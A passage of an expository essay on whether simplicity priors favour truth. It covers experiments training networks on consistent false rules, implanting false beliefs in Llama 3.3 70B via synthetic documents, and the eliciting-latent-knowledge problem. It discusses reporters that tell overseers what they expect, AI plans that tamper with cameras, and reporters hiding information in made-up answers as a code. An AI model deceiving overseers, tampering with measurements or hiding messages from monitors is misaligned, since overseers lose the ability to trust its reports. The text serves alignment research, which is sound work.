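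### Mathematics problems with two answers

A consistent falsehood may never fail in this way. Krestnikov tested this case in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

In one version of the data, the errors were random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next might contain an unrelated error. In the other version, the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. For example, a(b + c) might always become ab + c instead of ab + ac.

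A simplicity prior should produce different results in the two versions. A learner that compresses the data can store the correct rules and a consistent false rule once each, and both take about the same amount of space. Random errors follow no rule, so the learner has to store each wrong answer separately.

Researchers usually measure a network's preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. Suppose half the answers in the training data are wrong, and the errors come in 12 equally common forms. A network that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer about 4 percent, so the correct answer scores higher in every comparison.

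Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

A network that copies frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many forms the errors take. The table gives the average scores of four training runs at each size. The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions are equally long.

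| Parameters | Random errors: wins against one wrong answer | Random errors: share | One false rule: share | One false rule: share, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Against random errors, the largest of these networks assigned 59.0 percent of the probability to the correct solution. On a second set of problems from a different generator, a network of the same size assigned it 59.4 percent. The networks do prefer the correct solution, but by much less than the usual test suggests.

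Small networks spread probability over many strings that never occur in their data, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related experiment with no false answers, a network with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for one with 86 million.

The correct solution had no advantage over a single false rule at any size. The shares fall slightly below 50 percent, which Krestnikov attributes to the false solutions being 0.58 characters shorter on average. A text's probability is the product of its characters' probabilities, so shorter texts tend to be more probable. Matching the lengths roughly halves the shortfall.

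Frequency decided the outcome when the two systems weren't equally common. In another experiment with the smallest networks, the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, and the networks favored it in 72 percent of comparisons. When it supplied 80 percent, they favored it in 90 percent. (There is only one wrong answer to each problem here, so the simple comparison is fair.)

Krestnikov also replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in paragraphs from Wikipedia. After training on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs, networks favored the true version of a new paragraph slightly less than half the time.

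A network that scores 50 percent may still be able to tell the two systems apart. Half the solutions in the data are wrong, so a network that modeled the data perfectly would also score 50 percent. It might represent the correct rule and the false one separately, but Krestnikov measures only output probabilities. The 59 percent score for random errors is, strictly speaking, a small mistake about the data that happens to favor correct mathematics.

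### Compression as the explanation

The first version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this claim because neither experiment behind it holds up when the share is used instead of the usual test.

The first experiment used several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. When the number of false rules went from one to two, the networks divided the same probability between two wrong answers. This raised the correct answer's success rate in simple comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the probability stayed at about 48 percent. The higher success rate is therefore not strong evidence that the extra complexity counted against the false system.

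The second experiment used a single false rule for multiplication, which added a number from a stored table to the correct product. A longer table makes the rule longer to describe. In networks with 86 million parameters, as the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct answer's share of the probability rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when measured against only the one wrong answer in the data. It fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when measured against all the answers the table could produce. The networks hadn't fully learned the long tables, so they spread their probability over several entries.

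The one-entry table is an exception to the main finding. It is a single consistent rule that always adds the same number, and its answers are about as long as the correct ones. Yet the correct answer had an advantage in networks of every size, from 62.6 percent in the smallest to 55.6 percent in the largest. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result, so it remains unclear which properties let a false rule do as well as the true one.

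A third experiment kept the same possible wrong answers but changed the rule for choosing among them. For 47 × 6, which is 282, the false system might look up the last digit of 47 in a list of ten numbers, find a 4 in the entry for 7, and give 286. A network can learn this lookup. Other versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, or a calculation with all the numbers in the problem, which no network learned. These networks were larger and used a newer design, and Krestnikov tested them on new problems. The table gives the share of the correct answer.

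| How the data chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| From three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | – | – | – |
| From two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – | – | – |
| From one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
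| *One false rule, for comparison* | *50.2%* | *49.9%* | *49.5%* | *50.7%* | *49.3%* |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the networks couldn't predict the error. This pattern held in networks with up to 3 billion parameters.

The networks did not clearly come to prefer the learnable false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1 percent of the probability when compared only with the lookup's answer. Its share of the total probability fell below half because roughly a third went to wrong answers that the lookup would not have given. This may simply reflect greater uncertainty in the networks' arithmetic. The random and learnable versions also used different problems, which the networks may not have been equally good at solving.

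Despite its title, the paper concludes that compression has not been shown to be the mechanism. Learnable errors are both easier to predict and shorter to store, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. It does support the claim that these networks failed to filter out false structure when it was consistent or learnable. Falsehood as such made no difference, as we would expect from a simplicity prior, even if that prior isn't the cause.

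All these networks are tiny by current standards, and the true and false systems in their data were equally large and mostly separate. Outside such experiments, a false rule usually has to coexist with many true statements. One of Krestnikov's variations added checks that tied the false results to other areas of mathematics. The smallest networks then favored the correct solution in 70.9 percent of comparisons, up from 47.2 percent, and the 86-million-parameter networks did so in 60.5 percent. Krestnikov didn't measure the share for this variation and draws no conclusion from it, but the result suggests that a falsehood may do worse when it has to fit with other things.

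### Falsehoods among true beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this on a much larger scale by trying to make a finished language model believe things that aren't true. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a model that had already learned a great deal about the world. They chose 24 false claims of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
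- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- technical claims that look plausible until someone examines them, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. Another language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in the model's instructions, and with a technique that edits particular facts directly in a network's parameters.

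The researchers counted a belief as deep if it passed three kinds of test. The first checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, not the usual 350°F, should write that temperature into the software for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The second checked whether the belief survived pressure. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. The third checked whether the network's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

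Direct editing mostly failed. Instructions produced convincing behavior that often collapsed when someone challenged the model. Training on documents produced beliefs that usually passed the first two kinds of test, and some models argued back, citing details from the invented world. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference to its implanted beliefs, even when it was told to look for contradictions.

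Only the obvious falsehoods failed to take hold firmly. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, and the belief even affected its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They also trained a stricter probe on other implanted claims, both true and false, and tested it on one it hadn't seen. This probe classified most of the false claims as false, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

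Even when the stricter probe flagged a claim, the model might still have believed it. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have partly relied on traces of this difference.

The probability the model assigned to the false claim before the extra training was the best predictor of whether that training succeeded, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. The training worked better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly, but the apparent authority of the sources made no difference. More varied documents made the model more likely to apply the claim in unrelated tasks.

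These results fit the idea that a network's many true beliefs protect it only from falsehoods that conflict with them. Inverse-cube gravity conflicts with the length of the year, the tides and the paths of spacecraft, whereas almost nothing else depends on whether Dustin Johnson turned down a golf tour. Almost nothing else depends on whether the diamond was in the vault this morning either, so a few forged documents about it would contradict very little.

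The obvious falsehoods may, however, have failed because the model's original training data contained more text against them, rather than because they were incoherent with what it had learned. The correct law of gravity appears in that data far more often than the career of any golfer. Slocum and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, and Krestnikov's experiments show that frequency alone can determine which of two consistent systems a model favors. On either explanation, the model's earlier beliefs protect it, whether or not they are true. A model whose original data contained a well-supported falsehood would presumably resist correction in the same way.

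### Good routes from a bad map

A network can also learn a wrong model of the world from entirely true data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives the historical example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted positions in the sky accurately but implied that the moon's distance from the earth varied by a factor of two.

In the best-known modern example, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without ever showing them a map. Nearly 100 percent of the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between two new points 97 percent of the time. A probe could usually read the taxi's location from the networks' internal activity.

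Two further tests showed that the networks had not worked out the street map, although these results suggest that they had. If two taxis going to the same destination reach the same corner by different routes, the same turns should be possible from there. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for recognizing this, and one trained on random journeys scored 0.50.

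The researchers also tried to draw a map from the second network's routes, and got streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. So occasional errors in following an accurate map don't explain the impossible streets.

The bad map caused errors when the network was forced off its chosen route. When random legal turns replaced 1 percent of the turns chosen by the network trained on shortest routes, the share of its journeys that were valid fell from 99 percent to 69 percent. When 10 percent were replaced, it fell to 8 percent. The network trained on random journeys did much better, with 74 percent of its journeys still valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

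Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect Four to explain how such a bad model can make such good predictions. Players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that knows nothing about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because no column is likely to be full until near the end of the game.

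The paper also proves that a network that always predicted exactly which turns were legal, after every possible journey, would have recovered the true map. This differs from the vault case, where even perfect predictions of the video can't distinguish model A from model B. The correct street map gives better predictions than the networks' maps, but the predictions differ too rarely on ordinary journeys for training to correct the networks' maps quickly.

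Later work has improved the map. Teoh's team trained transformers on the same random journeys for six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary training gave a score of 0.65 for recognizing the same corner. The team then added a second task, in which the network's internal state had to contain enough information to predict its next state once the next turn was known. This encourages the network to summarize a journey compactly instead of looking back through the whole list of turns. The score rose to 0.71. When random turns replaced three quarters of the network's own, it completed 95 percent of its journeys, compared with 85 percent for ordinary training. Its map still had errors, but they were fewer and mostly local.

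This is some evidence that pressure toward a compact model also pushes a network toward the true one. But compactness alone wasn't enough. A network trained to predict several turns at once had internal states that were nearly as compact, and it handled detours equally well, but it scored only 0.64 on recognizing the same corner. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) continues work on this problem, using the Manhattan journeys to look for impossible paths and broken connections that tests of the next step miss.

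### Which assumptions recover Newton's law

Similarly, the network trained on orbits predicted them almost perfectly but produced a different law of force for each sample of solar systems. In the same 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues looked for what such networks learn instead of the true structure. They took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to draw the board. The boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board.

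The networks therefore seemed to group positions by which moves were legal next, which was all they had directly needed for their original training. This simplification loses information, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later in the game. It also made the networks less useful for new tasks. Those that grouped positions more by the actual board were better at learning other things about it, such as which player had more pieces.

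In experiments from 2026, Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure on orbits to the format of the data. They identify three assumptions that a network needs before it will represent Newton's forces. The first is that nearby positions are similar. The original network had to learn this because its coordinates came in separate bins. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without a reliable measure of distance, the network couldn't work out a force that depends on it.

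Continuous coordinates solve this problem but let small errors build up as the network feeds its predictions back in, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu's team corrected this with the second assumption, stability, by adding noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

The third assumption is that the next position depends only on the immediate past. Liu's team built it in by limiting the network to two past positions. Two are enough in Newton's physics, because they give the planet's location and velocity, but too few to fit an ellipse well. This explains why the network represented the force more precisely than it represented the ellipse.

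Fitting an ellipse still gave more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, as Newton's laws do, but they didn't test this.

They describe the three assumptions as minimal, and these are certainly much weaker than building in the law of gravity. But the people who set the amount of history to two already knew Newton's law. They also knew to look for forces in the network's activity, and their probes could find only quantities that somebody had thought to search for. If nobody knew a system's true laws, a researcher would have to guess both how much history to allow and what to look for inside the network.

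## Is the simplest way of answering questions about a world model the honest one?

Christiano and colleagues want to read a predictor's knowledge even when nobody knows what to look for inside it. They call this general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They train the reporter on questions that people can answer, and rely on training to locate the answers in the predictor's internal state.

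### Two reporters that fit the same labels

People would collect answers for training by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that they could follow its plans and any tampering would be obvious. They would then ask the trained reporter about a stronger AI's plans, which they can't follow.

As a test case, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. The two nets can be very different. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault," "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country."

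The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into one of the values the person uses. The human simulator ignores the points and uses only the actions and the predicted video. It may reason from the video as people do, without trying to please anyone, in which case it can't answer questions that are too hard for people.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that labels without mistakes don't favor a reporter that tells the truth over one that says what the questioner believes, because both fit the labels equally well.

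Better labels separate the two reporters only up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. A trusted operator exploits one and labels the result herself. Someone watching might check only a few of the others and miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates the watcher gets this label wrong. But another reporter could check all hundred, still using only human ideas, and fit every label the operator could supply. If a stronger AI then corrupted the camera through a transistor effect that nobody understands, this reporter would report that the diamond was safe.

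AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but a predictor may learn some facts in training with far fewer resources than any process that also explains them to people would need. Even the best labels people could obtain in practice would then omit some of what the predictor had learned, and a reporter that imitated well-taught people would fit all of those labels.

### Which reporter is shorter?

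If a direct translator and a human simulator both fit the labels, a simplicity prior favors the shorter one. At first, that seems to be the translator, which only has to specify where the predictor keeps each human concept. The simulator has to contain the concepts, people's beliefs about how they are related, and a way of drawing conclusions from them. The difference looks even larger for a reporter that answers a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator needs just a few concepts for this, while the simulator still needs most of its model of people, because almost anything in the video could affect what they conclude.

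Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's length depends only on how people think, while the translator's length also depends on how the predictor represents the world. For a question about how many people are in a room, the translator is short if the predictor represents solid bodies. It is longer if the predictor represents molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for physical fields.

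The figures in the table are invented. Each such layer adds 50,000 bits to the translator, and a simulator with its own model of people takes 1,000,000 bits. The last column is for a simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people. The predictor probably has one if people appear in the videos it forecasts.

| Layers between the predictor's concepts and ours | Direct translator | Simulator with its own model of people | Simulator with a borrowed model |
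|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 120,000 bits |
| 3 | 150,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 120,000 bits |
| 20 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 120,000 bits |
| 21 | 1,050,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 120,000 bits |

The translator and the self-sufficient simulator are equally long at 20 layers. At 21, a simplicity prior favors the simulator by 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1. A simulator that borrows is already shorter than the translator at three layers. Christiano and colleagues focus on the self-sufficient simulator because a method that only prevented borrowing would not affect it.

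They also give a more exact example in Conway's Game of Life. The predictor tracks every cell, but the people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these totals they infer objects, including one kind that moves diagonally at a steady speed. To recognize such an object, the translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes it up, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator stores only how the object behaves, which takes little more space for a large object than for a small one. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter. (This requires patterns that can't themselves be compressed much. A short program that drew the pattern would keep the translator short too.)

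Whether real networks are many layers away from human concepts is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example with atoms and fields isn't realistic, and worry more about messy differences that don't form neat layers. But if most of the concepts people care about are natural latents, a good predictor must contain them in some form, and the translation may be short.

If the translator could be arbitrarily long, the problem would be hopeless, because a simplicity prior would give a very long translator almost no weight. But the predictor's own complexity may limit the translator's length. If the predictor "knows" only the facts it uses to improve its forecasts, then the translator shouldn't need to be much more complex than the predictor plus a part that depends on how people think.

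But a predictor could represent the positions of the diamond and the walls without combining them into "the diamond is in the vault." The reporter would then have to combine them itself, and it isn't obvious how much computation it can do while still reporting only what the predictor knows. One suggestion is to take a program that extracts the answer from a record of the predictor's computation, and score it as a speed prior does, by adding its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 6-bit program that takes 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9. The predictor then knows whatever some program can extract with a score below a chosen cutoff. It wouldn't know the contents of an encrypted file in its memory, because any program that extracted them would score too high. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the vault's owner has only a few questions and can choose a cutoff high enough to cover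 them.

### Mistakes in the labels

If people make predictable mistakes when they label the answers, a human simulator reproduces those mistakes and a direct translator doesn't. Training then favors the simulator because it fits the labels better, not because of its length.

Suppose people label a million yes-or-no answers and get one in 10,000 wrong. A translator that allows for this error rate but can't predict which labels are wrong needs about 1,470 extra bits to encode the labels, while a perfect simulator of the people needs none. If the translator is 500,000 bits shorter than the simulator, as it is with ten layers, its total length including the extra bits stays shorter until there are about 340 million labels. If it is only 1,000 bits shorter, its total is already longer at a million labels.

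Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to make such mistakes rarer or less important. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people could drop the cases they were no longer sure about. People could also recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations. Christiano and colleagues think that an error rate as low as one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. They treat mistakes as a secondary problem, because both reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well.

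### Penalties other than length

Speed may distinguish the reporters when length doesn't. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while a translator can look up a conclusion the predictor has already computed. Training could therefore penalize slow reporters.

This runs into the same difficulty as before if the predictor is enormous. With 10¹³ variables, almost any question might require the translator to look at many of them, while the computing time needed to imitate a person stays the same. But nobody can draw every conclusion that follows from what they see, so a simulator that had to do well on hard questions would need a lot of computing time. The translator reuses the reasoning the predictor has already done, and this advantage grows as the predictor gets larger.

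The penalty works only if the training questions are hard enough to slow the simulator down but still easy enough for the predictor to answer. Neither reporter could answer questions about the contents of an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a suitable set of questions exists, but they think this approach is more promising than a penalty on length.

They also consider penalizing a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to compute what happens in the room before it can compute what the camera shows. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears an hour later. If asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the tear,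 because the tear determines whether a person would notice the theft. The penalty should therefore favor the translator, provided that it also counts the reporter's own computation. Otherwise a reporter could read only the earliest variables and recompute everything else itself.

However, what people will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he controls the camera, it is clear that the owner will think the diamond is there, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helped in training, the penalty would favor a reporter that fails to reveal the thefts the owner most needs to hear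 about.

Unlike a simulator, a translator is also specific to one predictor. It might check for the diamond by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would give nonsense with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Training could penalize reporters for working with many predictors.

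A simulator can escape this penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. The description may be short even if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, since a few laws can govern an enormous number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues wrote out a version of the penalty that estimates how specific a reporter is by looking for a smaller predictor that would work with it. Under that version, the simulator may not need the full description. It could store only the right predictor's size, which takes 20 bits for sizes up to a million, and give nonsense answers when paired with any smaller predictor.

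### Counting gates

A later proposal tries to fix this penalty by measuring reporters and predictors in logic gates, the elementary operations of a digital circuit. Large stored tables and long calculations both need many gates, so the count reflects both length and running time. A reporter's score is its gate count minus that of the smallest predictor with which it would still fit the labels, and the proposal selects the reporter with the lowest score. It also adds random gates to the smaller predictors so that a reporter can't identify the right one by its size.

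The translator depends on the whole predictor, so nothing smaller will do. The simulator needs only the predictor's model of people. The translator therefore wins if

gates in translator − gates in predictor < gates in simulator − gates in the predictor's model of people

Suppose the translator has 1,200,000 gates, the simulator 1,000,000, and the predictor 600,000, including 100,000 that model people. The translator scores 600,000 (1,200,000 − 600,000) and the simulator 900,000 (1,000,000 − 100,000), so the translator wins with the lower score although it is larger. If the predictor had only 250,000 gates, with the same 100,000 for people, the translator would score 950,000 and lose to the simulator's 900,000.

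Checking the predictor gate by gate no longer helps the simulator, because each check adds at least one gate to the simulator and only one to the smallest predictor that passes. A compact test might still constrain many gates at once, perhaps by checking the result of a long calculation instead of its steps. Nobody has shown that such a test is impossible, though it would have to meet demanding conditions.

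The proposal is weakest when the predictor is small compared with the translator. This is less likely if size is measured in gates rather than description length, because simulating a trillion atoms takes a huge circuit even if the laws fit on a page. But the translator's advantage isn't guaranteed to be large enough.

### The prize proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 won honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it dealt with every counterexample they had already published. The judges answered the winning ideas with further counterexamples.

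One winning proposal would require a reporter's answers to change gradually when the situation does. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts differ little, and the translator reports a theft in both. The simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. But the proposal has to measure similarity by how close the predictor's internal states are. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state represents, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change suddenly.

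Other winning proposals would reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers omit much of what the predictor knows, so they should be less useful. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. It might use made-up facts about the far side of the moon as a code. Limiting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other makes this harder. Even then, a case of possible tampering always leaves some facts unsettled, including whether tampering occurred.

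Several entrants suggested training a long series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adjusting the reporter a little at each step. An early predictor may be so simple that the translator is clearly the shorter reporter, and small corrections might then keep the reporter honest. Machine learning researchers often have a similar hope, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a bigger change. The judges' counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking moving objects and later begin to track cells. However little it relies on the cells at first, an honest reporter needs an entirely new translation for them. Adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler, and the reporter's honesty about each fact would then depend on how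 the predictor happened to store it.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems, so they reject any method if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, however rare. These counterexamples therefore don't show that training usually produces a human simulator. In the ELK report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method works in the worst case.

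### An honest translator with the wrong dictionary

Even if training could exclude every reporter that reasons like a person, leaving only those that match words to variables in the predictor and read off the values, the matching could still be wrong. This is a version of Putnam's problem about reference, except that the words refer to variables inside a network instead of things in the world.

From a logician's point of view, training searches for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the teacher's answers true, and this is its only standard of success. A speaker of a language can correct a linguist who mistranslates a sentence, but a predictor can't correct a misinterpretation of its variables.

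The easiest mistake for a reporter is to match the words "the diamond is on the pedestal" to the wrong variable, the one for whether the guards believe the diamond is there. The predictor probably has that variable if it models the guards. This reading fits the teacher's answers whenever the guards are right, and also when the teacher makes the same mistakes as the guards. The reporter doesn't need to simulate anyone, because the predictor has already done so.

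A simplicity prior does little to prevent this, just as it does little to prevent a single swapped pair of names. Picking out one variable among a million takes about 20 bits, whether that variable is the diamond's position or the guards' belief about it.

A reporter could also work out what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes it true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which Putnam used, such an interpretation exists if the answers are consistent and the predictor has enough distinct parts. This reporter is a human simulator with an extra step, so a simplicity prior should normally prefer the plain simulator. But the example shows that honesty requires more than translating the predictor's state so that the answers are true, because the translation must also use the intended meanings.

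One response is to have experts who study how networks work label parts of the predictor with what they represent, so that the reporter learns from evidence about the predictor's structure. The experts could also track each concept from when it first appeared in training, much as the name "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. This would supply the feedback that ordinary questions about the vault don't. But the reporter would also learn the experts' mistakes, and the experts would first have to be able to interpret large networks reliably.

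Even the intended dictionary can give a false answer. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible predictors for which a direct translator would answer that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it was, even though the plan contained enough information to work out its position. For example, a predictor might stop tracking the diamond once it had inferred that the camera was showing a recording, because the diamond would no longer affect the forecast. An honest reporter for such a predictor could be of no help to the owner.

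### Experiments with models that answer falsely

Researchers can test whether a simple reporter tracks the truth by building models whose answers are false in known circumstances. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 12 datasets and used them to train language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise. Their reporters were linear probes, which multiply each number in a network's internal state by a weight and add up the results.

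*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment on recurrent neural networks, explains that the probes are trained only on questions without "Bob." On those questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. A probe for the truth and a probe for what the model is about to say therefore fit the training labels equally well, as the translator and the simulator do, but the two probes give different answers when "Bob" appears.

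Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best method used contrast pairs, in which the same question appears with opposite answers, and recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the two scores were 0.95 and 0.25, the probe would reach about 0.87 on questions with "Bob." On questions harder than those in its training, it recovered 75 percent of the gap.

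So when the labels allowed either reading, these simple probes mostly found the honest one, especially in the middle layers, before the network had finished computing its output. This gives some support to penalizing late variables.

A linear probe is also far too simple to simulate a person, so it can only find what the network has already computed. It therefore can't be a simulator with its own model of people, but it could still read the network's representation of what somebody else believes. In these experiments, the competing signal was the model's own false answer, not the belief of a person deceived by a clever plan.

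The experiments are also easier than the vault because the models had learned from human text and the researchers could write down the correct answers, so people already had concepts for the facts. Finding the truth in these experiments probably involves few of the layers that make translation complex. The fall from 89 to 75 percent on harder questions suggests that probes succeed less as questions differ more from the labeled ones, but it doesn't show what would happen with facts that nobody could label.

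Tests closer to the vault would use sensor readings that look good either because all is well or because something interfered with the sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that researchers can do much of this work with existing AI systems. It calls for more and better tests, and for training AI systems to act in these settings so that researchers can measure success more directly. Such experiments would show whether a method still works when an AI is looking for plans that produce good readings, which tests with a fixed trigger like "Bob" can't show.

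### Asking why the picture looks normal

Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require translating the model's knowledge. It learns what the network's activity is normally like and flags departures, and it detected untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95.

That is a good score, but it could still mean many false alarms when thefts are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 vaults with ten thefts, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, set to catch nine thefts, would also raise about 1,500 false alarms. This assumes that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for thefts and for ordinary days. That many false alarms might be acceptable if a guard could open each suspicious vault, but not if the only evidence was more video.

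The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a more ambitious plan based on a similar idea. Researchers would first define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a network's behavior, then find an explanation of an important behavior, and finally check whether a new instance happens for the same reason. In the vault example, they might find that the predictor normally forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays on its pedestal and the camera works. If it forecasts the same picture because of replayed footage, that explanation fails, and the owner gets a warning even if nobody can identify the new reason.

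This would avoid the choice between translator and simulator, since nobody trains a reporter to answer questions. The center thinks the main technical risk is failing to find explanations that are specific enough, and says it has no simple intuitive reason to expect that finding them is feasible. An explanation as loose as "the predictor forecasts what the camera will show" would also apply to the replay, so the replay would raise no alarm.

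A tool that turned a network's internal activity into sentences would face the original problem again. If it were trained to produce descriptions that people judged correct, it would be a reporter too, and a tool that wrote what people expected to read would fit the same judgments as an honest one. Fluent sentences could also make the difference between the two harder to notice than a probe's single score would. A fair test would need cases like those with "Bob," in which the researchers knew the truth but the training judgments didn't show whether the tool was reporting it.

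## Can consistency alone pick out what a model takes to be true?

A reporter that imitates people can give answers that are each plausible but fit together badly. Christiano and colleagues considered using this inconsistency to detect such a reporter. People would run the predictor on many inputs, compare the reporter's answers, and penalize patterns that make no sense as a description of a single world.

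### The consistency penalty

In their worked example, a robber always tries to steal the diamond. Normally the vault's AI has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond seems safe. But some of its plans read the same memory location over and over, which raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent. The predictor represents this effect. People can see the repeated reading but don't know that it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent.

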